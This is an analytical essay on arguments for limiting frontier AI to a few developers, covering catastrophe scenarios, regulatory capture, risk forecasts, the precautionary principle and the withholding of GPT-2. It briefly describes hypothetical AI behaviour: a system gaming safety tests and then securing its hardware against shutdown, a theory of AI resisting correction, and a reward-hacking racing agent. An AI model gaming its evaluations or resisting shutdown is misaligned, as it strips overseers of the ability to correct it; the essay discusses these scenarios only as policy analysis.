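# Arguments from catastrophe for limiting frontier AI to a few companies and countries

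## What the argument says and who makes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Few organisations can do that work, and the cost alone keeps most of them out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Since 2019, some AI companies, researchers and governments have used the argument from catastrophe to support keeping the number small. They point to disasters that have not happened, such as an engineered pandemic, and conclude that fewer people should be able to build or use the strongest models. Critics reply that the evidence is thin and that the limits protect incumbents, the companies already at the frontier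 when a rule is introduced. They also fear concentration of power, in which a few companies or states control AI and the wealth and force it brings.

The restriction can take many forms. A company can withhold its own model. A government can require developers to get a licence before they train or release a model, set a compute threshold (a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies), or use export controls to limit what its firms sell or supply abroad. Developers or states can also agree to slow down together, which people in the field call pacing. Competitors might need an antitrust exemption to do this, because competition law might otherwise forbid their agreement. Much of the debate concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

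### The feared catastrophes

One fear is that AI will help people make weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates this with an invented story. A startup shares a bioengineering model with approved researchers, and within weeks the model leaks. An extremist group that has failed for years to make a lethal virus uses the model to design one, and millions die. Researchers can partly measure whether a real model would help such a group. They use "uplift" to mean the measured improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when using an AI model, and "marginal risk" to mean the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it.

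Another such catastrophe is a cyberattack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI-generated malware cripples a country's financial system or critical infrastructure.

Another feared catastrophe is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Hendrycks and colleagues also tell a story in which a system learns to pass its developer's safety tests without acquiring the aims the developer wanted. Customers come to depend on it, and once switching it off would be extremely disruptive, it begins to secure its hardware against shutdown.

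The word "catastrophe" covers a wide range of harms in these arguments. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. By that definition, crippling a single nation would be catastrophic only if the nation were India or China. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count, so both supporters and opponents of restriction can cite existential risk.

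### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Wide access to advanced AI makes a catastrophe more likely.
3. The public can trust, or governments can supervise, a small set of developers or states.
4. Governments or developers can enforce a restriction.
5. Therefore they should limit access to that small set.

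The conclusion also requires a judgement that the restriction would do less harm than it prevents, and people disagree about how to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against that harm. A person can accept step 1 and still reject any later step.

Hendrycks and colleagues support step 2 by arguing that when many actors hold a dangerous technology, it takes only one to cause devastation. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, if *p* is one in 100,000, ten holders produce a risk of about 0.01 per cent, and a million holders make a disaster nearly certain. A disaster does not require malice. If one research group believes that the benefits of releasing a biology model outweigh the dangers, it can release the model and so decide the matter for every group that disagreed. The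 formula leaves out defence, although the million holders include people who patch software and develop vaccines.

This reasoning also fits weapons better than it fits loss of control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) traces the danger to fierce competition among frontier companies, which favours more autonomous and therefore more dangerous systems. If that is right, restricting public access to AI would leave the main source of danger in place. Reducing the field from thousands of developers to six might do very little, although going from six competing developers to one might help.

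Step 3 is the most open to objection, for reasons given by Hendrycks and colleagues, who themselves favour restricting access. Governments afraid of terrorism might turn to intense surveillance and try to keep AI with a "trusted minority". That could become "an overcorrection, paving the way for an entrenched totalitarian regime". AI would let a state watch its people with far fewer willing officials. It could also help a regime survive its dictator's death, when such regimes have often fallen. Corporations that controlled powerful systems could manipulate their customers and drown out citizens in politics. The values of whoever controlled the systems might become permanent, including any mistaken ones. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism but could worsen inequality of power if governments or corporations misused it.

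They still recommend restriction. Developers would offer dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services, screen their customers, and show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing it openly. Controls on hardware and exports would limit who could obtain computing power. To guard against tyranny, they describe an ideal in which extremely dangerous systems either do not exist or belong to a democratically accountable body under strong checks and balances. No such body existed when they wrote, and until one does, the access controls would leave the models with the companies that built them. The Safeguards against terrorism are therefore much more readily available than those against tyranny.

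They are optimistic about step 4 because frontier training depends on high-end chips, which governments could track "much like uranium", and rising costs leave few buyers to watch. Tracking chips may slow the next frontier model, but it doesn't control open-weight models that are already out. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

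### Four positions

Which of four policies people favour depends largely on which steps of the argument they accept. Those who accept every step want to restrict frontier AI to a few companies and countries.

Others want everyone to stop. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a hostile critique, summarises the thesis of the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the claim that any superhuman AI will inevitably kill humanity. On that premise, nobody can build one safely, and a supervised monopoly is as deadly as an open market. Commentators often group this view with the case for restricting AI to a few, since both begin from step 1 and both would keep the strongest models from the public. The two views differ at step 3 and have very different effects on incumbents, who would also have to stop under a general halt.

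People with little else in common argue for spreading access widely. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes accelerationists, who regard AI as a leap for civilisation and regulation as a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more worried. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat catastrophic risks as a reason for resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb shocks, and argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse. Narayanan adds in a set of slides that many proposed defences against superintelligence require concentrating both corporate and government power, and that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping AI from spreading, makes shocks more sudden when they come. A follow-up essay from the institute,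 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. So someone can hold this position by doubting steps 2, 3 and 4 without denying step 1.

A last group would let anyone build frontier AI, provided they tested it, reported incidents and paid for any damage it caused. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this kind of legal liability alongside access controls, so the positions can overlap. Rules without a formal cap can also limit the number of developers if only a few companies can afford to comply. Hall et al. (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, warn that licensing, compute thresholds and costly compliance may, depending on their design, favour established laboratories by raising barriers for smaller developers and open-source competitors.

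### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit and at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A rule that helps a large company is therefore not capture if industry did not influence it, or if the public is better off even though the company lobbied for it.

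In the classic version of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, incumbents support strict rules such as licences to keep newcomers out. Critics of the argument from catastrophe usually have this version in mind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public may help companies turn the public's fears into "private moats". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that nobody has to be acting in bad faith. People can sincerely support rules that others profit from. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Sunday liquor bans on principle, while bootleggers supported them for profit.

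But capture can also mean weakening or preventing rules, and most of the evidence is of this kind. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, who worried mainly about regulation that was absent, weak or too focused on certain goals. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of mechanisms that enable capture. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Since catastrophe was not among the most frequent, the industry probably does not usually appeal to fear of disaster. Such appeals could still matter when companies make them. The study did not measure the effects of the tactics it describes, and a single licensing law could help incumbents more than dozens of complaints about red tape. Wei and colleagues also question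 whether accusations of capture are sincere when they come from companies with an interest in the outcome.

A related complaint is that talk of existential risk inflates the importance of AI companies and distracts from the harm they do now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into premises and disputes the causal ones. For example, it offers a simpler explanation for investment in AI, which is that ChatGPT drew the money and attention, and worry about existential risk followed.

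### Two meanings of "speculative"

Critics often dismiss the feared catastrophes as speculative. The word can mean that nobody has yet observed the event, or that no good evidence supports it. A full nuclear exchange between two great powers is speculative only in the first sense.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* divides risks into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and concentration of power, and speculative ones, and concludes that the existential-risk narrative functions more as ideology than as science. But although the paper classes concentration of power as observable, its worst form, a tyranny that AI makes permanent, is as unobserved as an AI-designed plague. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to setting "speculative risk" apart and then giving it low priority.

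A better approach is to grade the evidence, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues do in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). They took 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, the paper grades loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. It grades autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions.

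No study scored well on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues add that responsible researchers may never be able to get evidence that good for the most dangerous properties. The assessment also covers models only up to mid-2025. Its lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the selection probably favoured studies with striking results. Both would tend to raise the grade, which makes a modest one easier to believe.

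The feared catastrophes have always differed in how speculative they are. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were already using AI in cyber operations. Several developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. Systems at that time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published eleven months after that cut-off, still describes the evidence on catastrophic and existential risks as coming mainly from capability tests and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure, but it reports that actual harms are emerging.

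Evidence can also be strong for one part of a catastrophe scenario and absent for the rest. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations and from existential outcomes, and insist that evidence for one step does not support the whole scenario. A test in which a model breaks into a computer network is good evidence about cyberattacks but poor evidence about extinction. Policymakers have to decide at what point in such a scenario to act. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

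### Six questions for each case

Seven cases between 2019 and 2026, some of them proposals and some of them restrictions that took effect, show the argument in use. Six questions make them comparable:

1. What harm did the advocates of restriction foretell?
2. What evidence existed at the time?
3. Who kept access?
4. Who lost it?
5. Who gained?
6. What happened afterwards?

A warning has to be judged by the evidence available when it was made, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether it was well founded. Those who keep access to models under a restriction are also not always those who gain from it. A foreign rival may profit from a rule that never applied to it, and a company that keeps its models may lose customers because of the same rule. The aftermath is the hardest to interpret. If a restriction holds and no catastrophe follows, the restriction may have worked or the danger may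 never have existed. Cases in which the restriction failed or lapsed, or in which someone else soon released a comparable model, are more informative.

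## How uncertain catastrophe is weighed against likely concentration

Some critics of the argument from catastrophe regard harm from limiting AI to a few companies as nearly certain, because small groups have often abused great power. Nobody can put an upper or lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe. These critics say that supporters of restriction accept a nearly certain harm to avoid one whose probability is unknown, and they call this reasoning a Pascal's mugging.

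### Pascal's mugging and the reply

The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the stranger can raise the promised reward faster than Pascal's doubts grow. If Pascal always picks the option with the highest expected value (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), he has to hand over the wallet. Most people conclude that the method fails when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no limit.

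Some arguments about AI include virtually infinite future generations in their calculations. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In such a calculation, even a 1 per cent chance of affecting those generations outweighs every concern about people alive now. A one-in-a-billion chance would outweigh those concerns too, so evidence about the probability makes no difference to the result.

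The case for worrying about AI doesn't need infinite stakes. A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Calling the case a Pascal's mugging also assumes that the probability of catastrophe is known to be minute, but if nobody can bound that probability, it might be large.

Another reason to distrust very small estimates is that the assessment itself may be wrong, as Bostrom argues in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Anyone who derives a one-in-a-billion risk from a model of AI development has to allow for a mistake in the model, and mistakes are far more common than that. This argument doesn't show what the right estimate is. Giving every outcome an equal probability doesn't either, because the result depends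 on how the outcomes are divided. Dividing the future into extinction and survival gives the 50 per cent that some people call the humble estimate, but dividing it into extinction, tyranny, stagnation and prosperity gives 25 per cent.

Theory and indirect evidence support a substantial estimate of the risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the theory in five steps. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want from a system. Whatever goal the system ends up with, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it reach that goal. A system that is good at AI research could improve itself and quickly surpass people. When people notice that its goals are wrong and try to correct them, it will resist. By then it will be capable enough to stop them.

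The evidence is better for the early steps. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) gives an example of the first, in which an agent trained to score points in a computer race learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of finishing. Nobody has observed the last step. Reasonable people can reach very different estimates for the whole sequence. Someone who gives each step a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets about 8 per cent for all five, while someone who gives each step 20 per cent gets about 0.03 per cent.

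Critics mostly attack the later steps. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its chips and electricity until machines ran the whole economy, giving people many chances to stop it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, although he has since warned of existential risk from misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* answers that a superintelligence, by definition, plans and persuades far better than people, so it could earn money and manipulate people to get past such obstacles. That answer assumes much of what the critics dispute. The paper is more favorable to checkpoints that come before anyone builds such a system. Governments could use these checkpoints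 to halt development altogether or to restrict it to a few developers, since six are easier to stop than six thousand.

A different criticism is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as haste, malice and poor regulation, so society should fix those and need not study AI takeover. The paper replies that if every careless decision counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance on what to do. Finding out which failings matter would probably require studying takeover scenarios anyway. The criticism supports restriction because fewer fallible people would have access to frontier AI, but it also counts against restriction because each of them would have more power.

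### What restriction has to achieve

A simple comparison makes the dispute easier to follow. Restriction is worthwhile only if

(fall in the probability of catastrophe) × (cost of catastrophe) > (rise in the probability of abusive concentration) × (cost of abusive concentration).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and abusive concentration would do 20, and that restriction raises the probability of abusive concentration from 0.2 to 0.5. Restriction then adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 units of expected harm. To break even, it has to cut the probability of catastrophe by 6 ÷ 100 = 0.06. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, a cut of 0.006 is enough. The cut required therefore depends heavily on how much worse a catastrophe would be than abusive concentration.

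The total probability of catastrophe matters to the comparison only as an upper limit on how much risk a restriction can remove. With the first set of numbers, no restriction would be worthwhile if the total risk were 5 per cent. A restriction that removed nearly all of an 8 per cent risk would be worthwhile, but one that removed a single percentage point of a 50 per cent risk would not. So an expert's estimate that the risk is 20 per cent isn't enough to decide whether to restrict anything. Studies of marginal risk help more, because restricting AI can remove only the danger that AI adds.

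The harm from concentration should also be measured by comparing the futures with and without a restriction. The cost of building frontier AI already limits how many companies can do it, and abuses of power that would have happened anyway don't count against a restriction. If restriction raised the probability of abuse by only 0.05, the break-even cut in the probability of catastrophe would fall from 0.06 to 0.01. This comparison weakens the claim that restriction is nearly certain to cause harm, whatever the debates over licensing show about rules that entrench incumbents. But it doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for restriction, because a rule that has little effect on who builds frontier AI may also do little to reduce the danger.

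Setting the harm at 20 also assumes that society recovers from the abuse. If one abusive concentration in ten became a permanent tyranny with a harm of 1,000 units, the average harm would rise from 20 to 118. Even with the harm of catastrophe also at 1,000, the break-even cut would rise nearly sixfold, from 0.006 to about 0.035. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* counts only extinction as existential risk. That simplifies its philosophical argument, but using the same definition in this comparison would leave out permanent tyranny, the worst outcome restriction might cause.

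Concentration might even make a catastrophe more likely. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, weaker democracies could then fail to cooperate, and the world could become unable to deal with existential threats. They think neglecting such possibilities reflects a bias, but acknowledge that this claim needs empirical research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but leave the argument for a later essay. If they are right, the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against restriction. The severity of a catastrophe supports restriction only if there is already good reason to think that restriction lowers the risk.

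### How far the forecasts diverge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants made predictions and tried over several months to change one another's minds. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The next year AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The institute now also runs a regular panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round held in May and June 2026. Panel members considered one scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

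| Who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | The same catastrophe | 10% |

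The figures in the table are for different outcomes, so they can't show whether concern has grown. Even the lowest, about one in 260, is much too high for the argument to be a Pascal's mugging.

Individual estimates vary widely around the medians. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less, while three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. The organisers offered participants money for persuading others, but reported that few changed their minds. In the 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean was 16.2 per cent and the median 5 per cent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. In the same paper's poll of the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean before the event was 50.5 per cent, probably in large part because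 worried people are more likely to attend.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that the 2023 survey's framing inflated the danger. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the fourth. The answers were consistent across those versions, but all four asked about outcomes like extinction. On the related question of when AI could do most human work, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that different descriptions of the milestone moved the median by more than 69 years.

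O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. In a summary published by Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they answer "Our survey suggests not". The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

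In September 2026, much more alarming statements reached the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, drew over 110 million views after he accused frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher put the probability that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Staff at frontier companies know things outsiders don't, which is a reason to listen to them. But people often take up this work because they already fear the danger,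 and those who go public are not a random sample even of their colleagues.

Past accuracy might show which forecasters to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and domain experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Over all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate with views about long-term risk. The sceptics' poor record on AI progress is a reason to discount their low estimates of catastrophe somewhat, since the 2026 panel expects rapid progress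 to make a catastrophe about five times as likely. But it is little evidence of whether they misjudge the danger at a given level of capability.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. An insurer can justify an estimate by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact, though nobody has seen one, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how large an impact would be catastrophic. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases, and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and governance will develop. The estimates therefore rest on forecasters' judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these guesses have no more authority when expressed as percentages.

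A good track record can't show that a forecaster's guess about a very small risk is accurate, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The two differ on only about 1 per cent of questions, and only slightly on those. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by something on the order of ε², where ε is G's floor of 0.01. Random variation hides a gap that small until each has made about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. With the Brier score, which measures squared error, it takes about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, and no human forecaster will ever make even the smaller number.

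They also think the forecasts are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to aim high. Their underlying objection is political. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a government that restricts open models has to justify the sacrifice to the people who benefit from them.

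Defenders of forecasting reply that governments must judge a risk even if they refuse to put a number on it. A politician who calls a risk "negligible" has made an estimate, and listeners may understand the word very differently. Governments also plan for nuclear escalation with hardly any past cases to go on. With numbers, people can see how much a new event changes someone's estimate and can more easily identify warning signs.

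A stronger reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restriction is unnecessary, still less that it raises the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly want policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, but governments also need policies that work if the danger is great. Their argument shows that a survey's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent shouldn't go straight into a cost-benefit calculation, but it doesn't establish that the risk is small.

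Weighing catastrophe against concentration requires an estimate of how much a particular restriction would reduce the chance of catastrophe. This is harder to estimate than what those surveys provide, because only one of the two futures, with the restriction or without it, will happen. The rise in abusive concentration, 0.3 in the example, is no easier to observe. But the estimate of abuse has a better basis, because historians and economists can study past monopolies and dictatorships, though none of these had advanced AI.

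### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions without relying on probabilities. Under the version governments adopted for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Supporters of restriction can apply this directly to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

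Opponents of restrictions can apply the precautionary principle just as directly. If a restriction might lead to a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself permanent, that harm would also be irreversible, so under the principle governments should block the restriction without waiting for proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has similarly criticized strong forms of the principle, arguing that every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against risky choices forbids all of them. The Rio version avoids this problem because it calls for cost-effective measures, but a government still has to compare the two dangers to know whether a restriction is cost-effective.

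In practice, people often use the principle to assign the burden of proof. Hendrycks and colleagues place it on the developer who wants to release a model openly, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. Evidence about AI can't by itself settle who is right, because the two sides disagree partly about which mistake would be worse.

Other things being equal, a temporary restriction is better than a permanent release because it is easier to reverse. A legislature can write an expiry date into a licensing law, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. However, the companies that gained from the restriction would probably lobby to keep it, and a government that had used AI to entrench itself could ignore the date. The restriction stays reversible only while people outside the companies and governments it favours have enough power to end it.

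### Experts' ratings of both dangers

Most surveys cover either catastrophe or politics, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers both. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks.

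For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five possible levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, and again assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
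|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts did not rate power centralization as a much more likely harm than weapons and cyberattacks. The 95 per cent intervals overlap heavily, at 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for power centralization and 15.1 to 27.5 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, and 23.5 per cent included power centralization.

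The study counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Its scale put authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths in severity. If so, the study understates the harm from the worst concentration.

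The absolute numbers are probably too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The ranking would still be informative if this bias affected every risk equally. But specialists in weapons and specialists in political power may have each rated their own subject, so the ranking may partly reflect differences between the raters.

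The experts' expectation that pragmatic measures would reduce both dangers still matters, because the break-even comparison is between restriction and doing nothing, which is rarely the only alternative. Suppose testing and liability rules could cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.09 without concentrating power. With the first set of figures, restriction used in their place would have to cut it by 0.15, rather than 0.06, to be the better choice. The study can't show that such measures exist. The experts weren't asked which measures would work, and "pragmatic" was left undefined, so some of them may have had licensing in mind.

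The experts assigned governments and developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, and judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. One participant thought power centralization would persist because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". A restriction that relies on those developers would need outside supervision.

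According to the Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert on its 2026 panel sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. When no pace of progress was specified, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states in the top ten to stay about the same. Rapid progress therefore seems to raise the risks of both catastrophe and concentrated political power. Slowing AI down might reduce both risks, whereas limiting the number of developers without slowing them could reduce the risk of catastrophe while further concentrating power.

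### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms applies even when the talk leads to no restrictions. A 2023 *Nature* editorial raised this objection and argued that such talk also fuels competition between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. Loi and colleagues add that warnings about the distant future let companies appear responsible without reducing their profits. That is plausible when a company doesn't have to change anything in response to the warning, but much less so when it has to halt development.

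The best direct test is a study of public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) examined how different accounts of AI's dangers affect people's concerns. It used three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. Concern about present problems remained high even after people read dramatic warnings. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Online experiments can't measure the effect of years of headlines, or how a legislature divides its time.

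The evidence on politics is more anecdotal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. It finds the charge of distraction "largely unsupported", though it concedes that some trade-offs occur. A few examples can't show what politicians would have done if no one had raised concerns about catastrophe. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

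A real trade-off is most likely in funding. Loi and colleagues report that the funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend. But donors who fear extinction might not otherwise have funded work on discrimination or privacy with that money.

Some writers would prioritise present harms over the risk of catastrophe. Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers with limited resources should devote most of their effort to more urgent problems, because AI was nowhere near being able to threaten humanity. It cited signs that progress had slowed and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at a technician's level. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad that month, and the case for putting off work on catastrophic risk has become harder to make as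 AI has improved. A government that limits frontier AI to a few companies will still have to deal with the present harms those companies' products cause.

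## Two models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

A company can restrict frontier AI without any law by declining to release its own model. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs of English. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could break into computer systems. Both companies said they worried about what others would do with the models, and critics accused both of fearmongering.

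### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue an opening passage for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such a model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These harms are much less severe than a pandemic or a loss of control, but OpenAI reasoned in the same way, limiting who could have the model because of a harm that nobody had yet seen.

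OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, and published a paper and a version about 8 per cent of the size. Its evidence of danger was mostly writing samples hand-picked by its staff. By OpenAI's account, GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce a good passage, succeeded about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and sometimes described fires burning under water. The closest OpenAI came to demonstrating a misuse was a version trained on Amazon reviews that could write new ones with a chosen star rating. OpenAI offered no test of whether a spammer would do more damage with GPT-2 than without it, so it had no estimate of marginal risk.

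OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

Many researchers were unimpressed. Anima Anandkumar, then a director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Academics who wanted to check the results or build tools for detecting machine-written text could not use the full model unless OpenAI chose them as partners.

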